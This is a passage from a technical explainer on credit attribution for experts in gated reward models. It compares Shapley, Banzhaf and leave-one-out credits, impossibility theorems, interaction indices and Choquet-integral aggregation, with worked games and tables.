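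Leave-one-out effects can also be used to predict the margin, by subtracting the effect of each removed expert from the full margin. This is exact by definition when only one expert is removed. When both A and B are removed, it predicts −1.81, but the actual margin is again −4.

The difference between the weightings grows with the number of experts. With 20 experts, the Shapley fit gives a coalition of one expert 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten. The Banzhaf fit weights all coalitions equally, but about 74% of them have between 8 and 12 members. It therefore mostly describes models that have lost around half their experts. In the study by Dixit and colleagues, Mixtral failed after losing 40 of its 256 experts, far fewer than half. A fit that gives most of its weight to nearly complete models would be more useful to an engineer who plans to remove two or three experts.

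### Both needed, or either enough

The main limit of single-component credit appears with as few as two experts. Let the output be 1 if the reward model detects a flaw in a response and 0 if it doesn't. In the AND game, detecting the flaw requires both experts, while in the OR game either one is enough.

| Game | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
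| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each game the two experts are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their credits equal. The full model's output is 1, so efficiency makes the credits sum to 1. Each expert therefore gets 1/2 in both the AND game and the OR game. The argument doesn't use linearity or the dummy axiom, so any symmetric and efficient rule assigns these same credits.

The Banzhaf values are also 1/2 in both games, even though the Banzhaf rule isn't efficient in general. An expert's marginal effects without and with the other expert are 0 and 1 in the AND game and 1 and 0 in the OR game, and averaging them discards the order.

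In the AND game, removing one expert nevertheless makes the reward model miss the flaw, while in the OR game it changes nothing. Reading the credits of 1/2 as the loss from removing an expert is therefore wrong in both games. The leave-one-out effects distinguish the games, since they are 1 and 1 in the AND game and 0 and 0 in the OR game. But they add up to 2 and 0, so neither pair divides the output between the experts. A careless reader could also take the zeros in the OR game to mean that an engineer could delete both experts.

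With three experts, leave-one-out effects cannot distinguish a game in which any one expert is enough from a game in which any two are enough. Removing one expert changes nothing in either game, so the leave-one-out effects are all zero. The Shapley values are also the same in both games, at 1/3 each. The Banzhaf values differ, at 1/4 when one expert is enough and 1/2 when two are needed, but they are also 1/4 when all three are needed.

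### A million outputs and twenty scores

These examples illustrate a general limitation. With 20 experts there are 2^20 coalitions. The empty one is worth zero by convention, and the other 1,048,575 values can vary freely. An attribution summarises them in 20 numbers.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shapley value as a linear map from coalition values to credits. The map's null space, the set of changes to the coalition values that leave every credit unchanged, has dimension 2^n − n − 1. With 20 experts, the coalition values can change in 1,048,555 independent ways without changing any expert's Shapley value.

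*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three owners of training data. In the first case, each owner holds a different third of the data. In the second, the first two owners hold the same two thirds and the third owner holds the rest. Each owner's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, even though the first and second owners together are worth as much as the first and third in the first case and less in the second.

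They also prove a general version. For any list of Shapley values for three or more players, and any two different non-empty coalitions, there is a game with those values in which the first coalition is worth more and another in which it is worth less. A test that uses only the Shapley values to decide which coalition is worth more has two worst-case rates of correct answers, one for games where the first is worth more and one for games where the second is. These rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

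Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values. The result must have an exception for leave-one-out effects, because they perfectly rank the coalitions that lack exactly one member.

The theorem covers arbitrary games, but real games have structure. The same paper proves that ranking players by Shapley value picks the best coalition of each size when v is an increasing function of an additive score. A gated reward model under zeroing meets this condition if the output is the preference probability, because that probability is σ applied to a sum of contribution contrasts. An engineer could then use Shapley values to find the k experts that most favour the chosen response, though sorting the contrasts would give the same answer with less work.

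In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues compared training sets chosen by Shapley value with up to 50,000 random sets of each size. On clean data, the chosen sets did at best slightly better than the average random set. When many labels were wrong, they came close to the best random set or beat it. A mislabelled example is harmful in almost any training set, so a single value describes its effect well.

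Tian and colleagues likewise doubt that the negative result carries over to games that come from real models. They suggest splitting accuracy into separate games, one for each validation example. They assume that each player in such a game only ever helps or only ever hurts, and prove that sums of Shapley values are then informative about the output, given a suitable threshold. On a single preference pair, a gated reward model under zeroing satisfies this assumption exactly, because each contrast has a fixed sign. In the winner game, the Shapley values are −1/3 for A and 2/3 each for B and C. Each of the eight coalitions prefers the rejected response exactly when its members' values sum to more than 1/2.

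But the credits don't show how much total credit a coalition needs to catch the flaw. It needs more than 1/2 in the AND game, while 1/2 is enough in the OR game. One extra measurement, of either expert alone, would distinguish the two games.

### The impossibility theorems for feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a related result about input features. Suppose a model predicts loan defaults from income, credit score and other features, and an applicant wants to know whether raising her credit score would lower the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether she can tell from the attribution assigned to that feature.

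They consider attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's credits add up to the model's output on the example minus its average output over a baseline, a distribution of comparison examples. Completeness corresponds to efficiency. Their linearity is narrower than the axiom above. It requires that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Two popular methods have both properties. SHAP applies Shapley values to input features, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the example.

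The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the small window the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the window with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

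The proof constructs a model that depends on this feature alone and follows any chosen curve, such as a rising one, inside the window. By linearity and completeness, the feature's credit is the model's output at the current value minus its average output over the baseline. Part of that average comes from outside the window, where the model can take any shape, so raising or lowering the model there can bring the credit to any chosen number. A model with a rising curve and one with a falling curve can therefore give the feature identical credit, although increasing the feature has opposite effects in the two models.

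So no test based on the credit can beat random guessing in the worst case. A feature can have positive credit even if increasing it doesn't raise the output, and zero credit even if it is relevant.

To test whether the worst-case failures also occur in ordinary trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the credits to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

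Their alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs and observe how the output changes. They calculate that, for a ten-feature model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

Only part of this carries over to experts. An expert is either in place or removed, so it has no small window of nearby values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete features that take more than a few values, but an expert has only two states. The relevant theorem for removals is by Wang and colleagues, who adapted the same hypothesis-testing set-up to training examples, which are also either in or out. Their algebra holds for any kind of player. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric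 AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more broadly that methods for crediting features, data and components share the same techniques and differ mainly in what they credit.

The feature theorem becomes relevant again if an engineer wants to adjust an expert's weight slightly instead of removing the expert. In a gated reward model, the margin is linear in the weights if the engineer changes one weight and holds the others fixed. The theorem's richness assumption then fails, and the credits give the right answer. The assumption is more plausible for a design like DMoERM, where a neural network merges the experts' outputs.

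The counting argument also fails when the architecture is known. A rescaled game with 20 experts has over a million coalition values, but the 20 experts' own margins and 19 of the weights determine them all, since the weights sum to one. Twenty credits are too few to recover these 39 numbers, but an engineer with access to the model can read them off and calculate any coalition's margin exactly, without an attribution.

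### Fair division without prediction

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of removing a component. Kumar and colleagues describe it as one way to allocate the full coalition's total among the players. In the OR game, both experts caught the flaw and neither has a better claim, so it is reasonable to credit each with half of the one unit of output. That split doesn't imply that removing one expert would halve the output.

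Some uses only require dividing a total among its sources. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide a past change in a measure this way. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026), a study of fair credit for results, likewise treats the impossibility theorems as a separate matter because they concern explanations of model behavior.

*Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) divides credit this way using real data on which of 18 language models solved each of 880 programming problems. It computes exact Shapley values for an OR game, in which a group solves a problem if any member does, so the models that solved a problem share its credit equally. The resulting ranking nearly matched the ranking by individual pass rate, with a Kendall alignment of 0.980, where 1 means the same order. Leave-one-out effects would credit a model only for problems that no other model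 solved, so they are a better guide to which model the group can do without. The paper also compares the Shapley values with credits based on which models a router selected, and argues that a disagreement would mean the two measure different things, not that either is wrong.

This reply is correct, but the axioms still need a new justification. Shapley's axioms make sense for people who must share a payment and could complain about their share, but an expert in a reward model has no claim to a share. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique by statisticians, asks why importance should add up when features interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

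Division and prediction are also hard to separate in practice. A developer who learns that 60% of a reward came from length will probably reduce the weight on length and expect the reward to change accordingly. An efficient division doesn't guarantee that this prediction about the modified model is true. If she is considering one particular removal, she can measure v for the remaining coalition directly with a single evaluation.

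## Crediting pairs and larger groups: interaction indices

The Shapley and Banzhaf values give each expert 1/2 in both the AND game and the OR game, because they credit only single experts and have no separate term for what two experts do jointly. An interaction index also assigns credit to pairs of experts and, if the analyst wants, to larger groups.

Researchers agree on how to measure a group's joint effect in the presence of a given coalition, but not on how to summarise these measurements when the model has interactions among three or more experts and the explanation includes nothing larger than pairs.

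### Möbius coefficients and discrete derivatives

The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all members of S are present. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. If the empty coalition is worth 0, a single expert's coefficient is its output alone, and a pair's coefficient is

m(i, j) = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j).

This is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 in the AND game and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the OR game. Each expert in the OR game contributes one unit alone, so adding their contributions counts the same unit twice, and the coefficient of −1 removes the extra unit.

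For a larger group, the analyst subtracts the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it from v(S). This works out to

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over every coalition L inside S, including S itself and the empty one.

The coefficients of all the groups inside a coalition add up to exactly that coalition's value. But 20 experts have over a million coefficients, so the analyst usually sets a maximum group size, called the order. An order-two explanation for 20 experts has 20 single credits and 190 pair credits.

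Any such limit raises the question of where the larger interactions should go. At order one, the Shapley value divides each of them equally among its members. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, write the value as

φ_i = Σ m(R) / |R|, summed over every group R that contains i,

a formula long known in game theory. It explains why the AND and OR games look alike. An expert's Shapley value is 0 + 1/2 in the AND game and 1 − 1/2 in the OR game. An expert can also have a value of zero while taking part in several strong interactions of opposite sign.

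A Möbius coefficient describes a group with all other experts absent. The discrete derivative measures the same joint effect when a coalition T of other experts is already in place:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T with L), summed over every L inside S.

For a pair, this is the synergy expression from the winner game. In that game, the derivative for experts B and C together was −1 without A and +1 with A. An index that gives the pair one number has to average these two values somehow.

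Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, extended linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom to groups. The extended dummy axiom gives zero interaction credit to any group that contains a dummy. Together, these axioms require only that the index be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend on the sizes of S and T. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, call every such index a cardinal interaction index and describe the choice of one true extension of the Shapley value as an open question.

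### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Roubens and Grabisch settled the weights with a further requirement, the recursive axiom. For a pair, it sets the interaction of i and j equal to i's credit when j is always present, minus i's credit when j is always absent. If the single credits are Shapley values, the result is the Shapley interaction index:

I(S) = Σ [(n − |S| − |T|)! |T|! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ_S v(T), summed over every T that has no member in S.

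One way to compute it for a pair is to tie the two experts together, put this block and the other experts in a random order, and take the discrete derivative at the experts ahead of the block. If the single credits are Banzhaf values, the recursive axiom gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all coalitions of the other experts equally:

I_B(S) = (1 / 2^(n − |S|)) × Σ Δ_S v(T), summed over the same coalitions.

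Both indices also include interactions within larger groups. A group R that contains S adds m(R) / (|R| − |S| + 1) to the Shapley interaction of S and m(R) / 2^(|R| − |S|) to its Banzhaf interaction.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the recursive axiom a more intuitive form. The interaction between i and j is the Shapley value of the two merged into one player, minus i's Shapley value in the game without j, minus j's Shapley value in the game without i.

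Neither index divides the full model's output, v(N), among the experts and pairs. The Shapley values of the single experts already sum to v(N), so adding pair credits usually changes the total. The full model outputs 1 in both the AND and OR games, but the credits sum to 2 in the AND game (1/2, 1/2 and +1) and to 0 in the OR game (1/2, 1/2 and −1).

### Indices built for a chosen order

Four other indices take the order ℓ as an input. Three of them satisfy efficiency for groups, meaning that the credits of all groups with at most ℓ members add up to v(N) − v(empty).

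Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replace the recursive axiom with efficiency. Because efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom still allow many indices when ℓ is at least two, they add an axiom called interaction distribution. It applies to unanimity games, in which the output is 1 only if every member of a group R is present. Any group strictly inside R with fewer than ℓ members must get zero credit. A pure three-way interaction therefore adds nothing to the credits of single components in an order-two explanation.

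The resulting Shapley-Taylor index gives a group with fewer than ℓ members its Möbius coefficient. A group with exactly ℓ members gets

(ℓ / n) × Σ Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), summed over every T that has no member in S.

The uniqueness proof again uses unanimity games. Suppose R has at least ℓ members. By the dummy axiom, any group with a member outside R gets zero credit. By interaction distribution, so does any group inside R with fewer than ℓ members. The credits for the groups of size ℓ inside R sum to one by efficiency and are equal by symmetry, so each group gets 1 / C(|R|, ℓ). Linearity extends the result to every game.

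Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of the maximum size and correct the smaller groups so that the total comes out right. (The n in the name is the order, not the number of experts.) The correction is recursive. Moving from order ℓ − 1 to order ℓ changes the credit of a smaller group S by

B_(ℓ − |S|) × Σ I(S with K), summed over every K outside S with ℓ − |S| members.

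The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B_1 = −1/2 and B_2 = 1/6. They are the only coefficients that restore efficiency. At order two, expert i's credit becomes its Shapley value minus half the sum of its interactions with the other experts.

The KernelSHAP-IQ paper gives an example from a model of California house prices. For a house in San Francisco, the Shapley values credit both longitude and latitude with raising the price. At order two, where pairs can also receive credit, latitude's own credit almost vanishes and most of it goes to the pair, which is sensible because a latitude alone doesn't identify a city.

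Tsai and colleagues derive their indices by fitting instead. Credits for single experts are the best additive summary of a game, so credits for groups should be the best summary that also allows interactions up to order ℓ. They minimise

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ e_R]²,

where the inner sum runs over every group R inside S with at most ℓ members, including the empty group, whose credit is a constant. Faith-Shap uses the same weights μ as the Shapley fit for single experts, and must match the empty coalition and the full model exactly. Faith-Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally.

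Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only fit of this kind that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. They characterise Faith-Banzhaf by replacing efficiency with a version of 2-efficiency for groups. Under this axiom, if two near-duplicate experts are merged into one player, that player's interaction with a third expert equals the sum of the duplicates' interactions with it.

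All six indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They differ on the others:

| Index | Efficiency | Recursive | Interaction distribution | 2-efficiency | One best fit to all coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| n-Shapley | yes | no | no | no | no |
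| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | no | yes | yes |

At order two, these indices all credit a pair with its average discrete derivative when each of the other experts is present with probability x. They differ only in the distribution of x. Banzhaf interaction and Faith-Banzhaf set x to 1/2. Shapley interaction and n-Shapley draw x uniformly between 0 and 1. Faith-Shap draws it with density 6x(1 − x), which favours middle values, and Shapley-Taylor with density 2(1 − x), which favours small ones. On average, a third of the other experts are therefore present under Shapley-Taylor, compared with half under the other indices.

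### Three experts that must all agree

Suppose a reward model approves a response only if three experts all agree. The output is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other coalition. The only nonzero Möbius coefficient is the triple's, which is 1. An analyst who reports only up to order two has to assign that 1 to individual experts, pairs, or both.

Each pair's discrete derivative is 0 without the third expert and 1 with it. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both weight the two cases equally, so each gives every pair 1/2. Shapley-Taylor gives each single expert 0 and each pair 1/3. In the n-Shapley explanation, each expert gets its Shapley value of 1/3 minus half the sum of its two pair credits, or 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The table shows the credits and the outputs they predict.

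| | Constant | Each single | Each pair | Predicted, one expert | Predicted, two experts | Predicted, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| n-Shapley and Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

No expert lowers the output of any coalition in this game, even though the single credits are negative. The negative credits compensate for the pair credits, which have to be large enough to bring the prediction for the full set to about 1 but would then make the predictions for coalitions of two too high. A coalition of two contains one pair and two singles, while the full set contains three of each, so negative single credits lower the predictions for two experts relative to the prediction for three.

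No choice of credits makes an order-two explanation exact here. The constant must be 0 to match the empty coalition, the single credits must be 0 to match each expert alone, and the pair credits must be 0 to match the coalitions of two. The prediction for the full set is then also 0.

The size of the unavoidable error follows from the Möbius formula. If we reverse the sign of the prediction errors for coalitions with an even number of members, the eight errors of any order-two explanation must add up to −1, because the explanation's triple coefficient is 0 and the game's is 1. The largest error therefore can't be smaller than 1/8, and Faith-Banzhaf reaches this minimum by spreading the error evenly over all eight coalitions. If the empty and full coalitions must be exact, only the other six can have errors and the minimum is 1/6, which Faith-Shap and n-Shapley reach. Shapley-Taylor must also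 be exact for single experts, so each of the three coalitions of two has an error of 1/3.

### When the choice of index matters

The three-expert result generalises to a group of r experts who must all agree, with r at least two. Each order-two index gives the members of the group these credits:

| Index | Each single | Each pair | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 / [r(r − 1)] | 0 |
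| n-Shapley | −(r − 2) / (2r) | 1 / (r − 1) | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(r − 2) / [r(r + 1)] | 6 / [r(r + 1)] | 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −(r − 2) / 2^(r − 1) | 1 / 2^(r − 2) | (r − 1)(r − 2) / 2^(r + 1) |

The indices are linear, so the credits in any game are sums of these entries, each multiplied by the Möbius coefficient of its group. Setting r = 2 gives single credits of 0, a pair credit of 1 and a constant of 0 in every row. If no interaction in a game involves more than two experts, all four indices therefore equal the Möbius coefficients and predict every coalition's value exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the corresponding result at any order for n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. *TT-FSI* (2026), which computes Faith-Shap faster, relies on the same property.

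The Shapley interaction index agrees with the Möbius coefficients on the pairs but not on the single experts. It gives each expert its Shapley value, which includes a share of the interaction from each pair the expert belongs to. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that n-Shapley values equal the Möbius coefficients when the order equals the number of players.

With r = 4, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap no longer agree. n-Shapley has pair credits of 1/3 and single credits of −1/4, while Faith-Shap has 3/10 and −1/5. With r = 10, Faith-Banzhaf predicts an output of about 0.05 for the full set, but the actual output is 1. Only one of the 1,024 coalitions has a nonzero output, and it has little effect on a fit that weights all coalitions equally. Faith-Banzhaf is therefore a poor choice for explaining a reward that depends on many criteria holding at once.

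Both the model and the removal rule affect whether a game has larger interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg study models that are sums of terms with at most ℓ input features each. Their order-ℓ indices recover those terms if the analyst replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the remaining features. If the replacement values depend on the remaining features, the indices recover the terms only if the features are independent.

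The three-expert gated example, which is additive under zeroing, shows how large the interactions can be under rescaling. The pair coefficients are −0.125 for A and B, 2.29 for A and C, and 2.80 for B and C. The coefficient for all three experts is −2.06, so an order-two explanation leaves out a large interaction. It predicts these margins:

| Experts in place | Actual | Shapley-Taylor | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
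|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.26 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.34 | 2.26 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −0.66 | −0.74 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −3.66 | −3.74 |
| A, B | 0.875 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| A, C | 0.286 | −0.40 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| B, C | −2.2 | −2.89 | −2.54 | −2.46 |
| A, B, C | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

Adding pairs reduces the root-mean-square error, which was 0.83 for the Shapley values and 0.67 for the Banzhaf values. It falls to 0.42 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.30 for Faith-Shap and 0.26 for Faith-Banzhaf. However, none of the three predicts every winner correctly. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap wrongly predict that the rejected response wins when A and C are in place. Faith-Banzhaf has the smallest average error but predicts the wrong winner for the full model.

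Trained models can have interactions of much higher order. Bordt and von Luxburg decomposed several classifiers on small tabular datasets. They found that a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, relied on very high-order interactions to predict income. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also had high-order interactions, even though they were usually less accurate than models with none. So even when a model is simple to describe, an analyst can't assume that interactions of order two are enough.

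### The dispute over the extra axiom

Dhamdhere and colleagues defend interaction distribution with a model that has three features, each worth 1 alone, and a bonus c when all three are present. They expect single credits of 1 and an equal division of c among the pairs, which is what Shapley-Taylor returns. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs together get 3c/2. Subtracting half of these interactions from the Shapley values, as n-Shapley does, restores the total but leaves each single credit at 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

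If c is greater than 6, a feature that adds at least 1 to every coalition gets a negative single credit. The later Faith-Shap gives the same answer in this game. This will mislead anyone who reads a single credit as the feature's effect by itself, so Dhamdhere and colleagues have a good point. The amount of inflation also varies. If the output is 1 only when all n features are present, the pairs' Shapley interactions add up to n/2.

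Their other example is a majority vote, in which the output is 1 when at least half the voters are present. With n > 2 voters, the Shapley interaction of every pair is zero, which they find hard to accept in a game where the outcome depends on voters acting together. Shapley-Taylor assigns 2 / [n(n − 1)] to every pair and zero to each individual voter.

This example is less convincing. With three voters, the zero is the average of two cases: +1 when the third voter is absent, because both members of the pair are needed, and −1 when the third voter is present, because either member is enough. Shapley-Taylor gives the pair +1/3 because it puts more weight on the first case. The winner game is the same majority vote, except that A's absence counts as a vote for the rejected response. In that game, Shapley-Taylor gives B and C −1/3, marking them as redundant, although overturning A's preference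 in the full model takes both of them. The sign of the credit depends on which state of A is treated as its absence.

Tsai and colleagues criticize Shapley-Taylor for relying on small coalitions. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two, so one person alone produces nothing. The output of a larger team is its number of members minus p for every pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. A sensible summary would credit each person with about 1 and each pair with about −p.

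With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because that is what they produce alone, so it must give each pair +0.1 to reach the full team's output. This makes people who get in each other's way look cooperative. With p = 0.2, the full team produces exactly 0, and all the Shapley-Taylor credits are zero even though every team of two to ten people has a positive output.

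In a second example, which reverses the situation, the first family member to run a wind turbine gets an existing one free, and building several more brings a growing discount. Faith-Shap gives each pair a small positive credit of 0.07, reflecting the discount. Shapley-Taylor credits each member with the full 3 units from the free turbine, so it gives each pair −0.29.

Both games were designed so that the one-member coalition is an exception, which is the worst case for an index that takes its credits for single components from one-member coalitions. But such exceptions are plausible in reward models. An expert alone may be far outside the conditions in which the model was trained, and rescaling gives it all the weight, however little it had before. In the rescaled example, Shapley-Taylor credits C with −4 because C alone has that margin, although C's contrast in the full model is only −0.8.

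An engineer who wants single credits that are exact near the full model could apply Shapley-Taylor in reverse, starting with all experts in place and treating each removal as a player joining. The single credits are then the leave-one-out effects, and the pair credits measure what happens when two experts are removed together.

Faith-Shap's extra requirement, best fit, isn't neutral either, because the result depends on which errors are weighted most heavily. Tsai and colleagues regard the recursive axiom as a device for obtaining uniqueness and consider faithfulness more natural. Fumagalli and colleagues answer in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the Shapley interaction index is also a best fit. They keep the predictions from the Shapley values fixed and fit only the pair terms of the n-Shapley explanation to the remaining error. They prove that the best pair terms are the Shapley interactions if coalitions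 with one member, or with one member missing, have overwhelming weight. The proof requires at least four players and covers only pairs. For larger groups, they offer numerically checked conjectures.

The four-expert unanimity game illustrates the difference. The actual output is 0 for one expert and for three. The n-Shapley explanation predicts −1/4 for one and +1/4 for three, so the two errors are equal in size, while Faith-Shap predicts −1/5 and +3/10. Faith-Shap has a smaller error for coalitions of two and a lower overall weighted error under its own weights. Which index fits best therefore depends on the weights, which must be stated.

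Fumagalli and colleagues also object that all of Faith-Shap's credits can change when the analyst raises the order. A pair's Shapley interaction stays the same, and the n-Shapley explanation at each order builds on the previous one. This is convenient for someone who adds detail gradually, but it is irrelevant to whether the credits predict the effects of removing components.

Developers have not settled on one index. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present an estimator that supports up to ten indices. They follow earlier work in using Faith-Banzhaf at order two to explain how CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, combines image patches with words. An engineer can choose an index by measuring some coalitions that were not used in the fit, such as those with one or two experts removed, and comparing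 the results with each index's predictions. Faith-Banzhaf is unsuitable for dividing the margin because its credits may not add up to the margin.

### Synergy and redundancy in a gated multimodal model

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shapley interaction index inside a gated model called FL-I²MoE, which classifies inputs that combine two sources, such as a film's poster and plot summary. The model's prediction is a weighted mixture of predictions from several experts. Some experts specialise in evidence from one source, one in synergy between the sources, and one in redundancy. The players are the image patches and words that an expert receives, and the output is that expert's score for the correct class.

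The team computed the synergy expert's interactions between features from different sources. They only analyzed features that a separate attribution method had ranked as important, because there were otherwise too many possible pairs. They then paired the top 10% of features from each source and zeroed the features in 5% of those pairs, comparing the effect of choosing the pairs with the highest interaction scores with that of choosing pairs at random.

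| Dataset and measure | Intact model | Random pairs removed | Highest-interaction pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb, film genres (micro F1) | 0.6789 | 0.5703 | 0.5600 |
| ENRICO, types of app screen (accuracy) | 0.5479 | 0.5137 | 0.4795 |
| MMHS150K, hate speech in tweets (accuracy) | 0.7004 | 0.6796 | 0.6798 |

The hate-speech result shows no extra drop, although Kim and colleagues describe the larger drops as consistent across all three datasets. On film genres, random pairs already account for most of the drop. Only the app-screen result shows a sizeable difference. The interaction scores come from a single trained model per dataset.

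The scores are also rough, because the team averaged each pair's discrete derivative over only four randomly chosen coalitions. If every coalition was equally likely, that average estimates the Banzhaf interaction index, not the Shapley one. Zeroing a pair also removes each feature's individual contribution. Choosing both groups of pairs from the same pool of important features only partly corrects for this, since features in the pool can still differ in importance.

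Kim and colleagues didn't use negative interactions for the redundancy expert, because a negative value can have more than one cause. Suppose either of two features alone raises the score from 0 to 1, and both together also give 1. Their interaction is −1 because the features are substitutes. The interaction is also −1 if one feature alone raises the score to 1, the other has no effect alone, and the two together give 0. In that case, the second feature cancels the effect of the first.

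The team's alternative, the redundancy gap, is high when the stronger of the two features produces a large gain alone and both features together produce about the same gain. It is 1 for the substitutes and 0 for the cancelling pair. Removing the pairs with the highest redundancy scores did more damage than removing random pairs on all three datasets, though the extra drop was only 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

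## Combining expert scores with fuzzy measures and the Choquet integral

Interaction indices describe a model that is already built. A developer can instead combine the expert scores with a formula whose parameters are the interactions, which avoids estimating them afterwards. Decision analysts have long used such a formula, the Choquet integral, to rank options on several criteria. It replaces the usual weight for each criterion with a weight for each group of criteria.

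### From group weights to a score

The group weights form a capacity, also called a fuzzy measure. Gustave Choquet introduced capacities in 1953, and Michio Sugeno introduced the same idea independently in 1974. A capacity μ is a cooperative game, so it assigns 0 to the empty group. It must also assign 1 to the full set, and adding a criterion to a group must never lower the group's weight. Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, interpret μ(S) as the score of an option that is fully satisfactory on the criteria in S and has the lowest level on all the others.

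Suppose a reward model scores accuracy and safety from 0 to 1, and the capacity is 0.3 for each criterion alone and 1 for both. A perfectly accurate but completely unsafe response then gets 0.3. For a response with an accuracy of 0.9 and a safety of 0.2, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, which puts safety (0.2) before accuracy (0.9).
2. The response reaches 0.2 on both criteria, so multiply 0.2 by the capacity of both, giving 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
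3. Only accuracy rises further, by 0.7, so multiply 0.7 by the capacity of accuracy alone, giving 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
4. Add the results to get 0.41.

An equal-weight mean would give 0.55. A response that scores 0.55 on both criteria gets 0.55 under either rule, because neither score exceeds the other.

With n criteria and sorted scores x_(1) ≤ … ≤ x_(n), the formula is

C(x) = Σ (x_(i) − x_(i−1)) × μ(the criteria ranked i or higher), summed over i = 1, …, n, with x_(0) = 0.

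Changing the capacity of the single criteria moves the formula from the minimum to the maximum:

| Capacity of each criterion alone | Scores 0.9 and 0.2 | Scores 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 (equal-weight mean) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 1 (maximum) | 0.90 | 0.55 |

With more criteria, the Choquet integral equals the minimum score when every group except the full set has a capacity of 0, and the maximum score when every non-empty group has a capacity of 1. If the capacity is additive, the integral is a weighted mean.

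There is an equivalent formula that needs no sorting. If m(T) is the Möbius coefficient of group T in the capacity, then

C(x) = Σ m(T) × min(scores in T), summed over all non-empty groups T.

In the example, m is 0.3 for each criterion and 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the pair. The pair's value is multiplied by the lower of the two scores, so the overall score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41.

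*RIGA* (2023), a method for finding a decision maker's preferred option, uses a related property. If no pair of criteria is redundant, whatever other criteria are in place, the average of several equally good options scores at least as high as each option does. Here the score pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) both get 0.41, while their average gets 0.55.

### Preferences that no sum can reproduce

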